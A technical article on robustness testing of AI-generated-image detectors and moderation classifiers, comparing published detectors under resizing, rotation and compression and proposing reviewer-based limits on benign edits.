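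These models may also give different answers when asked the same question twice. In another invented example, a model changes its decision at random on 1% of calls. With 12 edited copies of each picture, about 11% of pictures would show at least one changed decision even if the edits had no effect. The tester can correct for this by also submitting each unaltered picture 12 times and comparing the two rates.

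## Testing synthetic-media detectors with resized and rotated images

A synthetic-media detector has to identify where a picture came from, while a moderation classifier identifies what it shows, which resizing doesn't change. People often can't tell generated pictures from photographs, so the detector relies on faint traces that resizing or rotation can remove without any visible change.

### How resampling erases or imitates a trace

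*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) describes these traces as low-level artifacts that cameras and image generators leave behind. Many generators enlarge a small picture internally, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen detectors, including NPR, which examines those patterns directly. Another, UnivFD, classifies the features that the pretrained encoder CLIP extracts from the picture. Watermark detectors search for a signal that the generator's developer added on purpose.

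Suppose a generator leaves a ripple too faint to see in a flat grey area, so a row of pixels has the values 101, 99, 101, 99. If software halves the image's width by averaging each pair of pixels, the row becomes 100, 100, and the ripple is gone.

Resizing can also create a trace in a real photograph. For example, doubling the width of a row with the values 90, 98, 92, 104 by linear interpolation gives 90, 94, 98, 95, 92, 98, 104, where every second pixel is the mean of its two neighbours. A detector that has learned to treat such regularity as a sign of a generated image could flag the photograph.

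A 10-degree rotation also averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns throughout the picture. Rotating a square picture by 90 degrees doesn't average pixels, but it makes every horizontal pattern vertical.

### The detector's own preprocessing

Before classifying a picture, a detector crops or resizes it to a fixed input size. Cropping discards most of a large picture, but shrinking removes fine detail. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) cropped their test images because shrinking smooths the relations between neighbouring pixels and can distort the traces that image generators leave.

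Cropping or shrinking a picture before classification can turn a small edit into a large change in the detector's input. The detector that Wang and colleagues developed normally takes the central 336 by 336 pixels, but if both the width and the height exceed 1,024 pixels, it shrinks the whole picture to 336 by 336. With a picture 1,000 pixels square, it therefore classifies only the central 11% of the area, at full resolution. If an uploader enlarges that picture by 10%, the detector classifies the whole scene, shrunk to less than a third of its enlarged width.

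A tester should edit the picture first and then run the detector's normal preprocessing unchanged, as Ricker and colleagues did. Without that preprocessing, the tester would be evaluating a different system from the one people use.

### Counting false alarms and missed fakes separately

The tester applies each edit to both real and generated pictures, changes one thing at a time, and keeps the decision threshold that the detector uses for unedited pictures. If the real pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are not, the detector may be recognising the format. On four benchmarks with this problem, Wang and colleagues compressed the generated pictures as JPEGs before testing. Ricker and colleagues left out pictures from one generator, Firefly, because files stored in the lossless PNG format had previously been JPEGs. Saving a resized picture as a JPEG would also mix the effects of resizing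 and compression, so the tester should save it losslessly.

Many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones. This average can hide a large change in either accuracy, as in this invented example.

| | Before resizing | After resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures flagged as generated | 5% | 20% |
| Generated pictures missed | 20% | 5% |
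| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are generated. Before resizing, the detector catches 80 of the generated pictures and wrongly flags 495 real ones. After resizing, it catches 95 and wrongly flags 1,980. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5% in both cases, but it wrongly flags 1,485 more real pictures after resizing.

The same problem may not show up in the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. If resizing raises every score by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, even though more real pictures cross the threshold.

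### Measuring a shift towards one class

Ricker and colleagues avoid both problems by working with the scores themselves. Let C(x) be the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that image x is generated. For an edit T at level l, such as resizing to 0.5 of the original size, the score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x)$$

A positive shift moves the picture towards "generated" and a negative one towards "real". At each level l, the tester averages the shift over the real pictures, which gives $r_l$, and over the generated ones, which gives $g_l$. The tester then adds the two, ignores the sign of the sum, and averages the result over all n levels:

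$$\mathrm{ATS}=\frac{|r_1+g_1|+\dots+|r_n+g_n|}{n}$$

Aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) runs from 0 to 2. If an edit raises the detector's scores for real pictures by 0.2 and lowers its scores for generated ones by 0.2, the changes sum to zero. Ricker and colleagues call this a lack of robustness, because the detector has become less certain but doesn't favour either class. If the edit raises both sets of scores by 0.2, the sum is 0.4, which they call a bias.

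A high ATS shows that a detector's errors lean towards one class, but not that the detector learned a false cue. Suppose a detector has correctly learned that a certain ripple means "generated" and its absence means "real". Shrinking erases the ripple, so the detector's scores for generated pictures shift towards "real" while its scores for real pictures stay the same. The sum is then far from zero, although nothing was wrong with the training data.

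### How uneven training data creates the bias

To show where such a bias can come from, Ricker and colleagues trained three small detectors on 800 real pictures and 800 matching pictures from the generator FLUX. Only the JPEG compression differed. They then measured how compression shifted the detectors' scores.

| Training pictures | Shift, real | Shift, generated | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
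| Both classes compressed at random strengths | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real pictures compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated pictures compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The detector that had seen compression only in real pictures learned to treat it as a sign that a picture was real, so it classified generated pictures as real once they were compressed. The third detector was trained on the same pictures, except that the experimenters had compressed the generated ones instead, and it learned to treat compression as a sign that a picture was generated.

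Resizing can teach a detector the same kind of rule. Suppose the real training photographs are 1,000 pixels wide, the generated images are 256, and preprocessing resizes them all to 336. This shrinks every real photograph and enlarges every generated image, so the detector can separate the classes by the smoothness that enlargement leaves. It will then tend to flag a real photograph that someone enlarged before posting. Ricker and colleagues cite earlier work by Rajan and colleagues, who found this kind of bias when real and generated training images had different resolutions, but Ricker and colleagues' own controlled experiment covers only JPEG.

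Applying the same edit to both classes can also hide which rule the detector learned. The two biased detectors had very similar accuracy when real and generated pictures were equally compressed, even though they made opposite errors. A tester can reveal the difference by editing the two classes differently, for example by comparing enlarged real pictures with untouched generated ones. This needs no additional runs, because the stored scores for 21 sizes between 0.5 and 2.0 already cover 441 pairings of real and generated sizes.

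### Six detectors under resizing

Ricker and colleagues applied the measure to six published detectors.

| Detector | Method | Training pictures (real / generated) |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | One linear layer on CLIP's final features | LSUN / ProGAN |
| DRCT | CLIP features, trained with reconstructed pictures | COCO / several diffusion models |
| RINE | Features from CLIP's intermediate layers | LSUN / ProGAN |
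| AIDE | CLIP features plus patches with the most and least fine detail | ImageNet / Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| SPAI | A model of the frequency patterns in real pictures | LSUN / a latent diffusion model |
| B-Free | Training on generated pictures made to match real ones | COCO / Stable Diffusion 2.1 |

The tests covered JPEG and WebP compression, resizing from 0.5 to 2.0 times the original size, rotation, and conversion to greyscale. The main datasets were 1,000 uncompressed real photographs and generated counterparts from models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney and FLUX. A second pair of datasets provided a check.

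UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI tended to give enlarged pictures higher scores, and UnivFD and SPAI gave shrunken ones lower scores. Doubling the size with bicubic interpolation raised UnivFD's average score from 0.07 to 0.16 on real pictures and from 0.34 to 0.50 on generated ones. Halving the size with bilinear interpolation lowered the average to 0.03 on real pictures and 0.13 on generated ones. A website that shrinks a generated picture could therefore lower its UnivFD score and make it more likely to pass as real.

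AIDE's scores fluctuated strongly from one enlargement to the next but were steadier under shrinking. B-Free showed the upward trend under enlargement only on the second set of generated images, and shrinking affected it more. Switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation preserved the trends but seemed to make the shifts larger.

AIDE is also an example of how a rise in accuracy can mislead. JPEG compression lowered its average score by 0.547 on real pictures and 0.528 on generated ones, for an ATS of 1.074. Yet compression raised its average accuracy and AUC on the main dataset. Its decisions depended mostly on the compression level, and the improvement came from a shift in scores that happened to suit these pictures.

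The estimates need a fairly large sample. The 95% confidence interval for AIDE's ATS under JPEG was 0.223 wide with 50 pictures per generator and 0.050 wide with 1,000. Ricker and colleagues found that 500 pictures per generator usually gave values close to the final values.

### Quarter turns change scores without interpolation

Rotation affected all six detectors. The ATS averaged 0.162 for real pictures and 0.13 for generated ones over both pairs of datasets. The next table gives the average scores of two detectors on the main dataset.

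| Rotation | UnivFD, real | UnivFD, generated | B-Free, real | B-Free, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 45 degrees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 90 degrees | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 180 degrees | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 270 degrees | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

When images were rotated by 45 degrees, B-Free's scores rose by 0.10 on real pictures and fell by 0.11 on generated ones, so they became less certain without favouring either class. At 90 degrees, its scores on generated pictures didn't change, but those on real pictures rose by 0.32, a considerable shift towards the generated class, even though B-Free's developers had designed its training to avoid bias.

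Interpolation can't explain that rise, because a quarter turn needs none. A half turn, which puts the picture upside down but keeps horizontal patterns horizontal, barely affected B-Free, so the direction of fine patterns seems to matter. Lorch and Böhme had earlier attributed detectors' errors on rotated pictures to directional patterns in generated images. That explanation is probably incomplete, because Ricker and colleagues found larger shifts on real pictures than on generated ones. Another possible cause is that few developers rotate pictures during training.

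The frame could also contribute, because software that keeps a landscape frame when it turns a landscape photograph on its side leaves empty bars at both edges. Testing with square pictures would remove this doubt. The study's angles are all multiples of 45 degrees, so its results don't measure the effect of the slight tilts most common in ordinary photographs.

### Rankings reverse between shrinking and enlarging

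Two comparisons from September and October 2026 cover newer detectors, but neither tests rotation. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* introduces CuRe, a detector trained to estimate how much of a blended image comes from a generated picture. Its developers compared it with four other detectors on AIGIBench, using 20 groups of fully generated pictures. They resized each picture before the detector's own preprocessing and kept every decision rule fixed. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

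| Relative size | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71.2 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| 0.75 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| 1.00 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| 1.25 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| 1.50 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 |

DDA was trained on photographs paired with nearly identical reconstructions, while GAPL was trained on the output of several thousand generators. Halving the image size lowered DRCT's accuracy by ten points and slightly raised GAPL's. Enlarging the images raised DDA's accuracy and lowered GAPL's. GAPL leads DDA by 17 points at half size, but DDA leads by one point at 1.5 times the original size. Testing only one direction would therefore have made the ranking of the two detectors seem much more certain than it is.

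Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GAPL on another benchmark, GenImage. Its balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% on unresized pictures to 88.2% at double size. Their own detector, PRL, stayed above 95% at every enlargement but fell behind both GAPL and DDA at half size. Although the three detectors responded differently to each edit, their averages over 14 settings of compression, resizing and blur were close, at 92.1% for PRL, 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for DDA.

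An image shrunk to half size can't preserve any pattern that repeated in fewer than four of the original pixels, so a detector that depends on the finest traces loses them. Enlarging keeps those patterns but spreads them over more pixels and leaves the image unusually smooth at the smallest scale. It also reduces the share of the scene that fits in a fixed crop. PRL and DDA were trained on the same pairs, which differ mainly in fine traces. This may be why PRL did badly at half size on GenImage and DDA did badly at half size on AIGIBench.

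Results depend on the dataset because the same scale factor produces different sizes from different originals. Halving a 1,024-pixel picture leaves 512 pixels, enough for a 336-pixel crop, but halving a 256-pixel picture leaves 128, so the detector must enlarge or pad it. Datasets also contain pictures from different generators. Without any resizing, DRCT scored 54.5% on AIGIBench pictures from ProGAN, an early generator, and 98.1% on those from BLIP-Diffusion.

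The two teams tested different versions of UnivFD, so readers can't compare its figures across the two papers. CuRe's developers retrained it on their own training pictures, while Wang and colleagues used the released version. Both teams also tested their own detector against competitors, which is a reason to wait for independent results before accepting the leading scores. Both papers report only balanced accuracy under resizing, so their figures don't show whether GAPL's errors on enlarged pictures are false alarms or missed fakes.

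### Crafted perturbations need a separate test

An attacker can also add a faint pattern calculated to mislead a detector. RAID is a dataset of 216,000 images altered this way, with l-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues calculated the patterns against seven detectors at once so that they would also work on other detectors. When they attacked each detector with patterns calculated against only the other six, its AUC fell by an average of 65% to 87%, depending on the budget. Random noise within the same limits lowered AUC by at most 16%.

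A detector that handles resized images well can still fail on adversarial perturbations. CuRe reports that DDA's balanced accuracy rose slightly when the AIGIBench images were enlarged by half. On RAID, however, DDA's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

Combining the two tests could make a detector look more robust than it is. If the pattern adds brightness to one pixel and removes it from the next, averaging the two cancels the pattern, just as it cancels a generator's ripple. Eddoubi and colleagues saved their pictures losslessly because later processing could make the attack less effective on other detectors, and they acknowledge that they didn't design the patterns to survive it. They don't report how much resizing or rotation would weaken the patterns. A tester who shrinks the RAID pictures before scoring them may therefore mistake a weakened attack for a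 robust detector. Each test should run on its own first, and any combined test should include patterns optimised to survive the edit.

### Watermarks under cropping, resizing and rotation

Developers add watermarks deliberately, so they can choose a signal that survives expected edits. The detector must still find that signal, and resizing or rotating the image moves it away from where the detector checks.

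Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, trained an image generator to put a hidden binary message in every picture. They report that the detector identified the source of more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. This is strong evidence that the message survives cropping, but the result doesn't cover rotation. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) placed rings in the frequency pattern of the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. They designed the mark to survive cropping, rescaling and rotation, using rings because a ring keeps its shape when it turns. Interpolation and lost corners can still weaken the signal. In both papers, the developers evaluated their own methods, using generators that are now several years old.

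For watermarks that carry a message, testers should report the share of pictures detected as well as the share of bits recovered. Suppose a detector accepts a 48-bit message when at least 41 bits match. An unmarked picture with random bits would pass about three times in ten million. If each bit survives a rotation with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the detector finds more than 99% of marked pictures. At 0.80, it finds only 23%, so the bit recovery rate alone would overstate the detector's performance.

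### A mass-moved budget for detectors

Of the four detector studies from 2025 and 2026, Ricker and colleagues, CuRe, and Wang and colleagues apply lists of edits, while Eddoubi and colleagues limit the change at each pixel. None of the four uses a Wasserstein budget.

The budgets used for object classifiers may be far too large for detectors. In a row of pixels with brightnesses 101, 99, 101, 99, moving one unit from each brighter pixel to its darker neighbour erases the ripple. This moves 0.5% of the mass by one pixel, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.005. Wu and colleagues used that distance as their largest budget against object classifiers. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel moves 200 times as much mass but leaves the ripple intact.

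A detector could therefore pass every test of whole-pixel shifts and still fail on changes within a tiny Wasserstein ball. Testers who use a Wasserstein budget should start well below 0.005 and measure how much mass has to move to remove the trace from generated pictures.

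## Checking with human reviewers which changes are benign

Robustness tests count a changed answer as an error, which is right only if the change to the image is benign, meaning that human reviewers would still make the same decision about the image. If the limit on how much an image may change is too loose, the test counts responses to real differences as errors, while a limit that is too strict misses failures on images that people judge easily.

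### Three questions for reviewers

A tester can ask people whether they see a difference between two pictures, whether both show the same content, or whether they would make the same decision about both. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. People may notice that a street photograph has moved sideways by nine pixels, but still recognise the same street and leave the picture online. If an edit crops the museum label from a photograph of a Nazi flag, the flag is still there, but a policy that allows such flags in educational settings may no longer cover the picture.

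Participants can easily mix these questions up. In a pilot for *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) asked people whether two images looked the same. Many were unsure whether to compare the objects or look for small defects.

For moderation, the relevant question is whether an edit would change the reviewer's decision, because reviewers apply a written policy and an edit matters only if it changes how that policy applies. A nearly invisible change to one word might do so, even though a visible tilt usually doesn't.

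Resizing a generated picture can change what reviewers decide about its authenticity, but the picture is still generated. If reviewers call the original "generated" and a shrunken copy "real", the shrinking has probably hidden a flaw such as a badly drawn hand. When a policy is about where a picture came from, the tester should therefore take the correct answer for a detector from records of how the picture was made. If the policy is instead about whether a picture would mislead viewers, the reviewers' decision is the standard, and cropping out a visible "AI-generated" label may change it.

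### Large movements of mass that people accept

Ghildyal and Liu asked 30 people to compare pairs of 256-pixel images side by side, with one image in each pair showing a shifted view of the same scene. The table gives the share of responses in which people called the two images the same.

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 93.3% | 80.7% | 56.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% |

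Most people noticed the nine-pixel shift, perhaps partly because the experimenters had told them that some images might be shifted. Such a shift rarely gives a moderator reason to change a decision. The shifted image is at a Wasserstein distance of about 9 from the original, which is 90 times a budget of 0.1.

Edits that people barely notice can still move a lot of mass. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) showed observers an original and an altered photograph and asked them to pick the altered one. They defined the detection threshold as the strength of the change at which 75% of answers were correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The threshold was 3.6 degrees for rotation, 3% for enlargement and 0.23 degrees of visual angle for a shift. As a share of the picture's width, the shift threshold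 depends on the picture's size and the viewer's distance from the screen. It is 3.2% for a picture that fills about 7 degrees of the visual field.

The next table converts these thresholds into mass costs, using the formulas for a uniformly bright picture 224 pixels wide.

| Barely noticeable change | Approximate Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Enlarge by 3% | 2.6 |
| Rotate by 3.6 degrees | at most 5.4 |
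| Shift by 3.2% of the width | 7.2 |

All three distances are at least 26 times a budget of 0.1. They also differ from one another, which suggests that changes with equal transport distances aren't necessarily equally visible, but the thresholds are too uncertain to prove it. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues give the enlargement threshold as 3% plus or minus 2 percentage points, and the shift threshold has an uncertainty of almost half its value.

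The Wasserstein distance seems to follow perception fairly well within any one kind of edit. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024), a dataset unrelated to the RAID images used to test detectors, measures how different edited photographs look to people. In each trial, an observer saw two pairs of pictures and chose the pair with the larger difference. The researchers used more than 20,000 such choices by 105 people to estimate how perceived difference grows with the strength of each edit. Perceived difference grew roughly linearly for rotations of up to 18 degrees, for shifts, and for rescaling of up to 9%, and the Wasserstein distance grows in much the same way.

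Daudén-Oliver and colleagues found that rotation was much more visible in a photograph with a marked horizon than in one without horizontal features. The Wasserstein distance might partly account for this difference, because tilting a bright sky above dark ground moves large areas of brightness, while tilting an even texture may not. The researchers didn't compare the Wasserstein distance with their ratings, but their data are public, so someone else could.

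### Small movements of mass that people may reject

A change with a small Wasserstein distance can still alter a reviewer's decision. For example, a reviewer may have to remove an advertisement that gives a model's age as 13 but leave up one that gives it as 18. If the age is in small print, brightening eight dark pixels could turn the 8 into a 3. In an evenly bright 224-by-224-pixel picture, each pixel holds 1/50,176 of the mass. If the extra brightness comes from pixels ten places away on average, the Wasserstein distance is 80/50,176, or about 0.0016, which is less than a third of the largest budget that Wu and colleagues used on ImageNet. Shifting the whole picture by eight pixels gives a distance about 5,000 times as large.

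Moving a few pixels can also turn a C into an O, complete a banned symbol or change the expression on a small face. The budget measures how much is moved and how far, so it gives no extra weight to the pixels that determine what the image means.

Some evidence suggests that people do give these areas extra weight. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, changed the same number of red pixel values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or around the eyes. People increased the change step by step until they noticed it, which took a median of 62 steps for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes. The experiment measured visibility, so it doesn't show how often such edits change a moderation decision.

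Per-pixel distances also give no extra weight to the pixels that carry the meaning. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see even when the per-pixel distance is small.

### Rotations and crops that change the correct answer

An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. If all ten digits are equally common, a test that allows half turns may penalise a classifier on about a fifth of the pictures for giving the answer a person would give. A quarter turn makes an N look like a Z, and an eighth of a turn makes a plus sign look like a multiplication sign.

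Surrounding details can prevent such confusion. A 6 on a footballer's shirt is still recognisable as a 6 in an upside-down photograph, because the player is upside down too. A limit set on isolated digits may therefore be too strict for full photographs, and one set on photographs may be too loose for isolated digits.

A crop can change the correct decision by removing context. A violent photograph may be acceptable in a news report but not without the headline, and a quoted insult may be acceptable only with the reply that condemns it. A crop can also cut out the only forbidden object in a picture, in which case the correct decision changes from "remove" to "allow" and the classifier should change its answer too.

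The percentage cropped is a poor guide to whether a crop is benign. A 5% crop of a photograph may remove only sky if taken from the top but the caption if taken from the bottom. A tester should record what each crop removes and have reviewers judge crops from different sides separately.

### Do image distances predict what people notice?

Several studies have found that per-pixel distances match human judgement poorly. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, built a database of human ratings of adversarial images and concluded that lp distances do not correlate with the ratings. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the ranking by l1 distance.

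Sen and colleagues also tested whether the earth mover's distance matches human perception. They recruited 68 crowd workers and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each worker applied ten kinds of change to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, gradually strengthening each change until the picture first looked different. If the distance matched perception, workers would stop at about the same distance for every kind of change.

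In Sen and colleagues' study, every distance failed this test, including all per-pixel distances, the earth mover's distance, a structural similarity index that compares local brightness and contrast, and a distance based on a neural network's features. With the cat photograph, people noticed a change at a much larger earth mover's distance when the change covered the whole picture than when it covered a small box. The l3 distance, which adds up the cubes of the pixel changes, came closest to a constant value but still varied considerably.

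The result from Sen and colleagues is weak evidence against the Wasserstein ball. They treated images as histograms, and their formula measures distance along a single line instead of between positions in a two-dimensional picture. If that line represents brightness, the distance between a picture and a shifted copy of it is zero. They also changed pixel values in place and told the workers that no rotation or cropping would occur. Their result does show that a distance called "earth mover's" isn't automatically closer to human perception.

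None of these studies had professional moderators or authenticity reviewers judge images from a Wasserstein ball, or examined whether an edit would change a moderation decision or make a synthetic image look real. Crowd workers' answers about visibility can't settle those questions because the workers had no policy to apply.

### People and networks on rotated objects

Reviewers must recognise a picture's content to make most decisions, so it helps to know how well people recognise rotated objects. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 147 pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some turned. The 24 human observers and the models chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

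| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With unlimited time, people answered in about two seconds on average and did as well on turned objects as on upright ones. With only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks, but they failed on different pictures. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, so a second network is a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

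The comparison exaggerates the networks' weakness with ordinary rotations. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the other poses, the five networks averaged 80.0%. Most poses also turned the object in depth, which can hide parts of it, whereas rotating a flat photograph hides only its corners. When the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, the networks scored between 91% and 100%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had already almost closed the gap.

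Viewing time matters for moderation because reviewers may have only seconds for each picture. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 study by Jolicoeur in which the time people took to recognise everyday objects grew linearly with the angle from upright. A rotation may therefore be harmless for a reviewer who has a minute for each picture but cause errors for one working through a long queue.

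The largest of the human comparisons is *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It tested 7,718 crowd workers on 14 changes such as noise, blur and frost, showing each picture for 200 milliseconds. No model matched people over the full range of strengths. These results don't help with rotation, since the researchers acknowledge that their measure of visible change applies only to pixel-level corruption and that geometric changes need a different one.

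### Setting a budget from reviewers' decisions

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's. About 2,000 crowd workers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The limit for each change was the strength at which human performance dropped significantly.

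One study set separate limits for accuracy and for consistency with people's answers to the original pictures. For contrast changes on ImageNet, accuracy held up to a visible change of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, but consistency held only up to 0.28. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if some answers become right as others become wrong. A moderation study should therefore track whether each decision changes.

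The limits also depended on the pictures. The accuracy limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. None of the eight changes was a rotation or rescaling, and deciding whether a picture contains a car requires no policy, so a moderation service can't reuse these limits. It can adapt the method as follows:

1. **Choose the edits and pictures.** Prepare each edit at several strengths, such as rotations of 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, using the same software and border fill as the robustness test. Include allowed, forbidden and borderline pictures, with enough text, symbols and faces to analyse separately.
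2. **Use the real reviewing conditions.** Ask the service's own reviewers, and give them the policy text, viewing tools and time that they normally have.
3. **Collect several independent judgements.** Have at least five reviewers judge each version, and show each reviewer only one version of a picture.
4. **Add unaltered controls.** Ask different reviewers to judge the original again, without telling them that it is unaltered.
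5. **Set the required level of agreement before seeing the results.** The budget is the greatest strength at which agreement with the original decision stays above that level, provided that it also does so at every smaller strength.

Controls are necessary because people sometimes disagree about identical pictures. In the study by Ghildyal and Liu, 6.7% of responses called two identical images different. If reviewers repeat the original decision on only 93% of unaltered pictures, no edit would meet a requirement of 95% agreement, because even the unaltered pictures fall short of it.

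The tester also needs to allow for chance in a limited number of judgements. If k of n judgements are unchanged, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 190 of 200 judgements are unchanged, the share is 95% and the interval is about 91% to 97%. If 19 of 20 are unchanged, the share is the same, but the interval runs from 76% to 99%. The next table gives invented results for a rotation test with 200 judgements at each angle.

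| Rotation | Unchanged decisions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 194 | 97% | 94–99% |
| 5 degrees | 192 | 96% | 92–98% |
| 10 degrees | 190 | 95% | 91–97% |
| 20 degrees | 181 | 90.5% | 86–94% |
| 30 degrees | 164 | 82% | 76–87% |

If the service requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 90%, the budget is 10 degrees. The share at 20 degrees is also above 90%, but its interval extends well below 90%.

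Setting the limit from the lower end of the interval is stricter for small studies than looking for a significant drop in agreement. A study with few judgements may miss a real drop, which would lead the tester to set too generous a limit. If the tester uses the lower end of the interval instead, a small study gives a tighter limit, which should widen as the tester collects more judgements.

The formula assumes independent judgements, but five opinions about the same picture are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, 200 judgements of 40 pictures carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval for 95% agreement widens to about 87% to 98%. Adding pictures therefore improves the estimate more than adding reviewers for the same pictures.

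High agreement can also reflect a shortage of forbidden pictures. If two reviewers each allow 95% of pictures at random, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Ollikka and colleagues correct for such chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For an observed agreement of 95%, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. The tester should include enough forbidden pictures and report the results for them separately.

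An average can hide a small group of pictures for which an edit is never benign. If ten of 200 test pictures are isolated 6s and 9s, a half turn may change the reviewers' labels for all ten and still leave overall agreement at 95%. The tester should exclude those pictures from the half-turn test or give the turned copies their new labels.

### Learned distances, smooth movement and separate limits

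A learned perceptual distance compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images. The best-known one, LPIPS, weights these features to fit human similarity judgements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people could see adversarial changes. The test covered seven kinds of attack, including the smooth displacement fields of Xiao and colleagues, at three strengths each. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of small changes on a common scale of visibility, which the Wasserstein distance hasn't been shown to do.

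LPIPS seems to be far too sensitive to rotations of large photographs. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues converted the scores of six distances to a common human scale and calculated the rotation at which each score would correspond to a visible change. For LPIPS on ImageNet, this threshold was 0.15 degrees, compared with 3.6 degrees for people. On MNIST it was 3.7 degrees, close to the human value. No distance matched people on every edit and dataset. The conversion relied on human ratings of changes such as noise and compression, so the exact size of the gap may depend on that choice.

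Small shifts cause a similar problem. Ghildyal and Liu took two damaged versions of an image, measured which was closer to the original, and repeated the measurement after shifting both versions by one pixel. The LPIPS ranking reversed for 2.8% of the 256-pixel samples. Their version of LPIPS, which adds filters to make the network less sensitive to shifts, reduced this to 0.7%.

Whether lower scores on shifted images count as errors depends on what people are asked. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that LPIPS predicted human judgements less well after shifts of a few pixels. This comparison assumes that the shifts wouldn't change the judgements. The assumption is reasonable when people judge which of two images is closer to a third, but less safe when they judge whether two images look identical, since people noticed a two-pixel shift in 44%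 of Ghildyal and Liu's responses.

Even a perfect measure of visibility wouldn't show whether a change matters under the policy. The change from 18 to 13 might be almost invisible but could alter the decision, while a 10-degree tilt is obvious and may not. A learned distance can help a tester find edits that people won't notice, but reviewers still have to check whether those edits change a decision.

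Smooth transport plans are meant to exclude isolated dots. The limit that Hu and colleagues proposed is on the variance of the movements in a plan:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|j-i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(j-i)\Big\|^2$$

Here i and j are pixel positions, and the total mass is 1. Shifting the whole picture by any distance gives zero variance because all the mass moves in the same way.

A calculation suggests that this limit wouldn't exclude the dots. If 0.5% of the mass moves by one pixel and the rest stays in place, the variance is about 0.005, because almost all the mass has the same movement. A plan that rotates an evenly bright 224-pixel picture by 10 degrees has a variance of about 254. Any limit high enough to allow the rotation would therefore also allow the dots.

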